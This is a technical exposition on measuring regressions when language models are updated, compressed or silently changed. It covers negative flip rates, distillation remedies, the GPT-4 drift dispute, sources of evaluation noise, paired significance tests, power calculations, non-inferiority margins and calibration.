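The negative flip rate comes from research on image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Even updating from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced a rate of about 3%.

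A developer who keeps the old model avoids every negative flip but gets no improvement either. Yan and colleagues looked for a compromise in *focal distillation*, which trains the new network to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = Σᵢ (α + β·cᵢ) · ½‖new scores for xᵢ − old scores for xᵢ‖²

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old network labels training image xᵢ correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much on images the old network got right as on those it got wrong. In a test with two smaller networks of the same design, the method cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation, with β = 0, gives equal weight to imitating the old network's mistakes and its correct answers, and it cut negative flips to 3.90%.

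The lowest rate, 1.70%, came from ensembles. Yan and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 networks for the old version and 16 others for the new one, which cancels many of the mistakes peculiar to a single network. An ensemble of 16 takes roughly 16 times as much computation to run, so they treated it as a target for methods that need less. *ELODI* (2022) tried to reach that target with a single network. The paper also notes that negative flips include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so a developer cannot find them all by checking only the answers that were nearly tied.

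Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same pattern in BERT models that classify sentences. Repeating the fine-tuning with only the random seed changed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items in the four tasks they highlight. On a task of recognising duplicate questions, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the answers went from right to wrong. For systems that produce structured output, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that up to three in ten of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

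Xie and colleagues also tried both remedies. When only the seed changed, an ensemble removed 56% of the negative flips on average and distillation removed 31%. For the move to the larger BERT, distillation removed 36% and an ensemble 21%. They also trained 20 models and kept the one that disagreed least with the others, which lowered the negative flip rate from 4.3% to 2.8% without adding computation when the model is used. That figure is based on only about 200 sentence pairs.

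Their results on individual language skills are more worrying than the averages. They used the CheckList method to generate 500 sentence pairs for each skill, and found that a model tended to pass or fail nearly all the pairs in a test together. On one test of active and passive sentences, the old model made almost no errors and the larger one lost 90% of the items. Distillation reduced that loss to 0.7%, but on a test of paraphrases it raised the loss from 12.5% to 99.9%. Those figures come from a single seed, and over five seeds distillation roughly halved the average loss. Still, a developer who saw only the overall reduction in flips would not expect distillation to make a model fail nearly every item in a test.

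Echterhoff and colleagues applied the idea to generative language models. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a description continues, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers were negative flips. Positive flips must have been about 10.4%, so correctness changed on roughly a fifth of the questions.

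Their remedy, MUSCLE, starts from the new model's adapter and trains it further. If the model being trained predicts the next token of a training example correctly, the training moves its probabilities towards the new model's, and otherwise towards the old model's. This reduced negative flips on HellaSwag to 6.10% and, unexpectedly, raised accuracy to 79.53%.

Some of that reduction would follow from higher accuracy alone, because a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to make new ones. Yan and colleagues had proposed a correction for this:

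relative NFR = NFR / (accuracy of baseline × error rate of candidate)

The relative negative flip rate divides the observed rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently. By MUSCLE's figures, the relative rate was 52% before the extra training and 41% after it. So about half of the reduction in the observed rate came with the gain in accuracy, and the rest came from closer agreement with the old model.

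Summaries have no single correct answer, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each one by the words it shares with a reference summary, and count a negative flip whenever the candidate scores lower than the baseline. The rate for the Llama update was 49%. Because even the smallest drop counts, the rate would be about half for two equally good models. The researchers also report the average size of the drops, which is more useful.

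### Flips after compression

A developer who compresses a model wants a smaller copy that behaves the same, so any flip in an answer, from right to wrong or wrong to right, is a bad sign. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied six quantisation methods to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips. When the researchers instead removed whole layers from a model, flips rose steadily with each layer removed, while accuracy barely changed.

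Rounding errors repair nearly as many answers as they break, even though a question with four options has three ways to be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B, the gap averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

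Suppose a model with those rates initially gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. After the change, it gets 30 of those wrong. About 53 of its 400 wrong answers also change, and if a third of these become correct, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers have flipped between right and wrong. The gains and losses only roughly cancel, and how closely they do depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. The 48 flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Including such changes would raise the flip counts by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

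Whether users would notice the difference is harder to establish. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part questions on a ten-point scale, and the score of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to 7.02 after 4-bit quantisation. However, the score of the 13B model rose from 6.52 to 6.81 after the same quantisation, which they attributed to noise in the grading. If noise can produce a rise of 0.3, a fall of 0.4 is not strong evidence that the answers got worse. The answers themselves are better evidence. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit model mistakenly capitalised the second word of each sentence. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, since a compressed model can change many benchmark answers without visibly getting worse at a particular job.

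### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that it was getting worse, and a test by three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm this. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

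All 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", whatever the number. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and the original test had measured which answer each one gave by default. When a version wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and then said that none worked, without trying any.

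Narayanan and Kapoor based their argument on the difference between capability and behaviour. A model acquires most of its abilities in its long initial training, which companies rarely repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those abilities the model uses for a given prompt. They therefore expected behaviour to change often while capability stayed much the same. They raised a similar objection to the study's programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had added text around the code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

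The researchers revised their test. The edition of October 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. For GPT-4, the two kinds of number moved in opposite directions:

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes answered correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
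| Composites answered correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

After the update, about 48% of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and about 15% went from wrong to right. The net fall of 33 percentage points understates how much the answers changed. The first edition showed only the changes from right to wrong.

The revised table also conflicts with the claim that the March version nearly always said "prime", since that version recognised 70% of the composites. The two tests used different numbers, which may explain the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, so that a model could not rely on the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor and more than half are even. The March version could have recognised many of the composites with small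 factors and still have been guessing on the rest.

### Lost ability or a changed default

A version that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, whichever answer it gives. A developer can check whether a version distinguishes primes from composites by subtracting the share of composites it calls prime from the share of primes it calls prime. For GPT-4, this difference was 97.6 − 29.4 = 68.2 percentage points in March and 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 in June. So on the revised test, the June version had not only switched its usual answer but also almost stopped distinguishing primes from composites with that prompt.

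That still does not show that the June version had lost the ability. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the June version gave only an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage had come from writing out the steps. A differently worded prompt might have made the June version write them too, but neither of the two prompts in that comparison did. The evidence supports a large change in behaviour, including a failure to follow an instruction, but does not settle whether the ability was lost. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) went further in slides from October 2023, saying that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

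A developer can test this by rerunning the lost items with several reworded prompts, or with a worked example in the prompt. If the correct answers come back, the model still has the ability and a new prompt may be enough. If they don't, it is more likely that the model has lost the ability, although some untried prompt might still work.

The distinction helps with the repair, but it doesn't help a customer whose product has just stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that a program that passes GPT-4's answer straight to a compiler fails when the answer contains extra text, however good the code is. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

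### A regression in one slice

A comparison of more recent models shows how narrow a regression can be. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked models to write a priority queue, a data structure that always returns the most urgent item first. The prompt for the Python version included 64 doctests, which are short examples in a function's documentation that a computer can run as tests. Programmers keep them in the file to catch later mistakes. Claude Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 kept 100% of the doctests in their output, but Haiku 3.5, released between them, kept none.

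A benchmark that checks only whether the finished code works could miss that a model has left out tests it was given. When given 28 tests in the programming language Rust, the larger Claude models Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote correct programs but left out every test, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. A team that had switched from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 would have found the loss only if its suite included cases that checked whether the model kept tests supplied in the prompt. A team that began testing with Haiku 3.5 would have had no earlier result for comparison and might have taken the omission for normal behaviour.

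Jacopin used a single programming task, and the results for the three older Opus models come from one attempt each, so the percentages may not hold for other code. Comparing the text of long answers can also turn up changes that make no difference to the user. In the same study, Opus 4.6 produced six different Rust programs in ten runs at temperature zero, and all of them kept the 28 tests and passed them.

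### When a flip is an acceptable price

Yan and colleagues found negative flips between every pair of networks they compared, so a developer has to weigh what each flip costs. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way of accounting for failures that have a reasonable price, such as a mistaken refund. If pₖ is the probability of failure type k in one request and Lₖ the damage it does, the expected cost of these failures per request is

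cost = Σₖ pₖ · Lₖ

Suppose the 1,000 items at the start of this section are customer conversations at an online shop. Each of the 60 gains saves $5 of an employee's work, for a total of $300. Fifty of the losses cost $5 each, but the other ten are wrongful refunds of $40 each. The losses come to $650, so the update makes the shop $350 worse off even though the accuracy is unchanged. If the losses cost less, an update with the same flip rate could save the shop money.

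Abbas and colleagues keep severe harms out of this sum. For a leak of sensitive personal data or a dangerous medical error, they require the probability, pₖ, to stay at or below a limit, εₖ, regardless of gains elsewhere. If one of the shop's 60 losses revealed a customer's address, the savings on the other conversations would not justify the release.

Losses may also deserve more weight than gains of the same size, because customers have built habits and software around the answers that used to be right, and nobody yet relies on the new ones. This is a reason to train the candidate to agree with the baseline, but doing so can increase the total number of errors. When Yan and colleagues moved from a small image network to a larger one, focal distillation prevented about 20 negative flips per 1,000 images and added about 5 errors overall. In another update, which combined a larger network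 with more training data, it prevented about 12 flips and added 48 errors, a trade that would benefit few products.

Compatibility is least useful when the old model performed poorly. Phi 1, a small model from Microsoft, solved 3.4% of the school mathematics problems in one of MUSCLE's tests, and its successor solved 30.0%. Training the successor for compatibility with Phi 1 lowered its score to 27.0% and reduced negative flips by 0.04 percentage points. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether it is desirable for a model to agree with Phi 1.

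Most companies that rent a model cannot retrain it, but if the losses fall mainly in one slice, they can rewrite the prompt for that slice or keep sending its requests to the old version for as long as the provider offers it. In 2023, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

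## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a baseline model answers 85% of 1,000 test items correctly, and a new candidate scores 83% on the same items, having lost 60 correct answers and gained 40. The drop may be a real regression, or it may be *noise*, meaning differences that appear even between runs of the same version. A developer who confuses the two may hold back a good update or release a bad one. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" while bugs were degrading Claude's answers.

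### Where noise comes from

At temperatures above zero, the serving code picks tokens partly at random, so the same version may answer an item correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If it answers correctly with probability p, the chance that one of two runs is correct and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 18% when p is 0.9.

The choice of test items adds noise even when the answers never vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would change nothing. But a model that can answer half of all such questions will typically score about five above or below 50 on any particular hundred, so a different hundred could easily reverse the order. If pᵢ is the probability that a version answers item i correctly,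 the variance of its score on a randomly chosen item has two parts:

total variance = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Var(pᵢ) reflects how much the items differ in difficulty, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects the randomness of the answers. A shop that only wants to know whether its assistant still handles a fixed list of cases can ignore Var(pᵢ), because it isn't using those cases as a sample of others. If it wants to know how well the assistant will serve customers in general, it has to include both terms.

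A model judge can also give the same answer different scores on different occasions. The developer can measure this by having the judge score the stored answers twice. Since the answers don't change, any difference in scores is noise from the judge.

On most services, a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is. Engineers often blamed parallel processors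 that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He shows that this is not the main cause, since a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

Horace He asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he replaced the calculations with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second serving program adopted the approach. With such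 a fix, rerunning the baseline produces no flips, although a harmless change to the weights or hardware can still change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely.

Agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, also depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limit and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the benchmark became easier because the agent could install large libraries and run tests that needed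 a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Stored baseline answers are therefore not enough for comparing agents. If the developer ran the baseline in spring on one cluster and the candidate in autumn on another, the difference may come from the cluster. Running both versions side by side, with the same limits and at the same times of day, avoids this. (Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect.)

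Even under fixed conditions, one run of an agent is a poor measurement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 runs of three models on SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the standard deviation of one run is 1.5 points, that of the difference between two runs is about 2.1, so an apparent gain or loss of two or three points may be noise.

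### Running the same version twice

Before comparing versions, a developer can run the baseline twice under the planned conditions and count the items that flip between right and wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, did this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on 25,282 items. Repeating the same command flipped 1.31% of them. Changing the serving program, the number of graphics processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8%, although none of these changes should matter in theory. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.15 points, but accuracy on one of the six benchmarks moved by more than half a point.

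An 8-bit version of the same model flipped 8.71% of items, far more than a rerun did, but the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy did not fall. Another version, which used 8 bits for the attention calculations and the stored results they draw on, flipped 9.03%, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Kübler and colleagues use this pair to criticise Dutta and colleagues, who had proposed flips as a measure of the damage done by compression. The criticism is fair for accuracy, since the two flip rates are nearly equal and only one version became less accurate. But Dutta and colleagues wanted to know whether a compressed model still behaves like the original, and the 8-bit version clearly changed more answers than noise would explain.

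When answers are random, it helps to run the candidate twice as well. Let pᵢ be the baseline's probability of passing item i and qᵢ the candidate's. On average, with independent runs,

flip rate between versions − mean flip rate within versions = average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Suppose rerunning either version changes the result on 8% of items, and the two versions differ from each other on 10%. The extra 2 percentage points could mean that one item in fifty switched between always passing and always failing, or that the probability of passing changed by about 14 percentage points on every item. Running the same items more times would distinguish these cases, which might need quite different repairs.

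Rerunning only the lost items is misleading. Some of the 60 losses were bad luck, so some will pass the second time even if the candidate is worse. The developer should also rerun the 40 gains, because some of those were good luck and will fail the second time.

### The paired standard error and McNemar's test

The standard error estimates how far a measured difference would typically stray from the true one if someone repeated the experiment with a new sample of items. To calculate it for the 1,000 items, let dᵢ be 1 if the candidate lost item i, −1 if it gained it and 0 if nothing changed. With L losses and G gains among N items, the average drop is

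d̄ = (L − G)/N = (60 − 40)/1,000 = 0.02

The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Every flipped item has dᵢ² = 1 and every other item has 0, so the average of the squares is just the flip rate:

Var(d) = (L + G)/N − d̄² = 0.10 − 0.0004 = 0.0996

standard error = √(Var(d)/N) = √(0.0996/1,000) ≈ 0.010

z = d̄ / standard error ≈ 2.0

If the versions were equally accurate, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so by the usual convention this drop is barely *statistically significant*. The 95% confidence interval, d̄ ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from a drop of 0.04 to 3.96 points.

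A developer who had only the two scores would have to treat them as independent and add their variances:

standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,000) ≈ 0.016

This gives z ≈ 1.2, which looks like noise, but the calculation ignores that both versions answered the same items. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when the developer compares the two versions item by item.

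The statistician McNemar reached nearly the same formula in 1947 by another route. If neither version is better, every flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The 900 items that did not flip have no bearing on the matter. In 100 tosses the expected number of losses is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 losses are two standard deviations too many:

z = (L − G)/√(L + G) = 20/10 = 2.0

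McNemar's statistic is the square of z. With small counts it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The probability of 60 or more losses in 100 is 2.8%. Counting equally lopsided results in both directions doubles it to 5.7%, while the approximation with z gives 4.6%. Whether the example is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on which test is used. Kübler and colleagues recommend the exact test in one direction because they only want to know whether a compressed model got worse. That is reasonable if the developer chooses this test before seeing the results.

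On the larger set of items, pairing the scores made the drop easier to distinguish from noise. The drop of 0.79 points had a paired standard error of 0.19, and a drop that large would occur by chance about once in 59,000 times. Treating the same scores as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.44 and a z of 1.8.

### How many items a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true drop δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so δ = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of items gives

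n = 2.80² × (flip rate − δ²)/δ²

This is a special case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). If results change on 10% of items, detecting a drop of 3 points takes 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 860 items. If the two versions were tested on different items, detecting a drop from 85% to 82% would take about 2,400 items for each version.

| True drop | 5% of items change | 10% change | 20% change |
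|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. The table also shows that the test in the original example, with 1,000 items, would detect a true drop of 2 points only about half the time.

Inconsistent judging greatly increases the number of items needed. Suppose a judge marks 10% of answers wrongly at random. A true drop of 3 points then appears as only 2.4, because wrong marks hide part of it, and the apparent flip rate rises from 10% to about 24%. The developer would need about 3,300 items instead of 860, so improving the judge may take less work than writing more items.

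In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two scores. If each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730. But the example assumes that the models' answers contain no randomness, so a real test would usually need more.

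McNemar's test counts only the items that flip, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to. They ran the baseline ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the flips that one 4-bit version caused. The missing 14% are a concern for a regression suite because they include any answers that the baseline always got right and the candidate now gets wrong. The shorter set suits quick checks during development, but the developer should run the full suite before release.

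### Repeated answers and related items

Scoring each version on the average of K answers per item reduces the noise from randomness in its answers. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the variance is divided by K, while Var(pᵢ) stays the same. If the pᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the variance of a single version's score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

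Averaging many answers helps more in paired comparisons, where much of the effect of item difficulty has already cancelled. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the developer treats their scores as independent. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

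For the same total number of answers, adding new items is at least as good as repeating old ones, because new items reduce both parts of the variance. Repetition makes sense when good items take a lot of work to write, as they do for agents. If the model answers each of 100 items ten times, the developer should calculate the standard error from the 100 item averages, because the 1,000 answers are not independent.

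Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating each item. In the example with evenly spread difficulty, the total variance for one answer per item is 1/4 at temperature 1, and two thirds of it comes from random answers. At temperature zero, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the choice of items, so repetition cannot reduce it. Miller adds that lowering the temperature may also shift the average score. If customers use the product at temperature 1, a test at temperature zero doesn't measure the behaviour they get.

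Items can be related too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for one Anthropic model's score was three times the simple one. For a paired comparison, the formula first adds up the differences within each group of related items, or *cluster*:

standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of [Σ over items in the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄)]² )

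If the items in a cluster rise and fall together, their sum is large and so is the standard error. Suites that generate variants from templates are especially prone to this. Suppose the 1,000 items were ten rewordings each of 100 customer messages, and all ten rewordings of a message always changed together. The developer would in effect have 100 independent observations, and z would fall from 2.0 to about 0.6. Xie and colleagues found that a model tends to pass or fail nearly all the sentence pairs in one CheckList test, which suggests that this scenario is plausible.

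### Intervals for small suites

The confidence intervals above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, but the average of only a few may not. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set, and checked how often the interval contained it. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. Miller's correction for clusters also failed with little data.

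The failure is easiest to see when a version passes every item. If it gets 20 out of 20, the estimated variance is zero, so the standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 items can't prove that the version never fails. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from about 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely has almost the same lower limit.

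For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the versions' results. Their main simulations are somewhat biased towards this method because the simulated data follow its assumptions. When they changed those assumptions, the method still generally did no worse than the standard formula.

The exact form of McNemar's test works with any number of flips, but it cannot detect a change when there are too few. If five items flip and all five are losses, the two-sided p-value is 6.25%, so a slice needs at least six flips for a result to be significant at the 5% level. An online shop with three refund cases cannot use a significance test on them, so it has to rerun them many times and read the failures.

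### Checking many slices at once

A large suite may have a hundred slices, each with its own test. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A developer who looks for the worst slice will therefore nearly always find one that seems to have regressed. Checking the results repeatedly as they arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm, and sequential tests correct for this.

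The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of the hundred uses a level of 0.05% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.48, and detecting the same drop takes about 2.4 times as many items. Using the 5% tests as a first screening and rerunning every flagged slice on fresh items often needs fewer items. If the first round produces five false alarms, the chance that any of them survives the second is only about one in four.

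Kübler and colleagues compared three ways of combining several benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is spread widely. The second method compares the largest standardised drop on any benchmark with simulations of how large the largest drop would be by chance. It works best when only one benchmark has suffered. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks, performs between the other two. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests is significant at 5%, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

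Their main claim, that the tests can detect a drop of 0.3 points, has the same problem. It comes from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, with a pooled probability of 2.5%. They tested 13 compressed versions, and dividing the 5% threshold by 13 would lower it to about 0.4%. The drops of 0.61 and 0.79 points in two other versions easily meet that threshold, but the 0.3-point drop may well be chance.

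### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no worse"

If the developer had tested only 100 items and found six losses and four gains, the drop would again be 2 points, but z would be about 0.6. The developer could truthfully report no significant drop, even though the 95% interval would run from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 8. If a rule releases every candidate without a significant drop, a developer can pass most easily by testing very few items.

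Anthropic's measurements of agents show how easily this misreading arises. The engineers describe the differences in score between the strictest limit and three times the recommended resources as within noise (p = 0.40), and suggest allowing that range. But scores across the range differed by almost 2 points, and the result does not rule out a real effect of that size. Elsewhere in the article, they more cautiously advise scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testing conditions match.

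A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Before the comparison, the developer chooses a margin m, the largest drop that would be acceptable. The starting assumption is that the candidate is worse by at least m, and the developer releases it only if the data rule that out:

d̄ + 1.96 × standard error < m

With a margin of 3 points, the original candidate fails because its drop could be as large as 3.96 points. The candidate tested on 100 items fails by more, since running too few items now counts against a candidate. A candidate with 50 losses and 50 gains among 1,000 items passes because its drop is unlikely to exceed 1.96 points.

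The two kinds of test can also conflict in the other direction. The Llama version that lost 0.79 points was almost certainly worse than the original, but the upper end of the interval for its loss is about 1.2 points. A developer with a margin of 2 points could therefore accept it to reduce running costs.

If 10% of items change and the versions are equally accurate, showing non-inferiority within 3 points with 80% power takes about 870 items. If the candidate is really 1 point worse, only 2 points of the margin remain, and the number rises to about 1,960. No formula supplies the margin, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Slices where wrong answers do different amounts of harm need separate margins, and each slice needs enough items to test against its own margin.

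### Changes in the model's confidence

An update can cause problems without changing any answers if it changes the model's confidence, meaning either the probability it assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words. Many products use this confidence to decide when a person should check the result. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

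An update can make a model more confident without changing its answers at temperature zero or making them more accurate. Suppose an update doubled every score that the model gives to candidate tokens. The highest score would still be the highest, so the number of flipped answers would be zero. But if there were only two tokens and their scores differed by 1, the probability of the higher-scoring token would rise from 73% to 88%.

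In practice an update may alter answers and confidence together. Say both versions again get 850 of 1,000 items right, and the shop sends every answer with less than 90% confidence to an employee:

| | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 95% | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| **Baseline** | 45% | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| **Candidate** | 95% | 960 | 832 | 128 |
| **Candidate** | 45% | 40 | 18 | 22 |

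The accuracy is the same, but 128 wrong answers now reach customers without a check instead of 40. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ over groups of (answers in group / N) × |share right − average confidence|

It is zero for the baseline and 8 percentage points for the candidate, whose confident answers are right only 86.7% of the time.

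This measure is noisy in small groups. With 40 answers at 45% confidence, the share of right answers has a standard error of about 8 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero. The developer needs the baseline's score on the same items, and a rerun of the baseline to see how much the score varies without the change.

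The *Brier score* is easier to test because it is calculated separately for each answer: (confidence − 1)² if the answer is right and confidence² if it is wrong, with confidence written as a fraction. A lower score is better. The average rises from 0.0875 for the baseline to 0.1275 for the candidate, and the developer can take the difference on each item and calculate a paired standard error as before. Wrong answers also raise the Brier score, so a rise points to the model's confidence only when accuracy has stayed the same, as it has here.

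## Detecting that anything at all has changed

A regression suite needs correct answers, written criteria or a judge, and someone has to choose its cases. An online shop that rents its language model also needs a simpler daily check of whether it is still getting the same model as yesterday, because the provider can change the model or its system prompt without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that altered system prompts for Grok, xAI's chatbot, reached users of the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

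Running a whole benchmark often enough to catch such changes is expensive. DailyBench tested five hosted models four times a day, but it cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days. Comparing the answers from two dates, without checking whether they are correct, is cheaper. This is useful for detecting silent changes by a provider and for checking changes that should not affect the answers, such as new serving code. It would be pointless for a model that the developer has just fine-tuned, since that model is already known to have changed.

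### The two-sample problem

Write P(y | x) for the probability that the old version gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the same probability today. The two versions are equivalent on a set of prompts if

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set and every answer y

The shop cannot see P or Q, so it collects answers from both dates and uses a *two-sample test* to judge how plausible it is that they all came from one distribution. The answers within each set differ from one another, and the tester uses that spread to estimate how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

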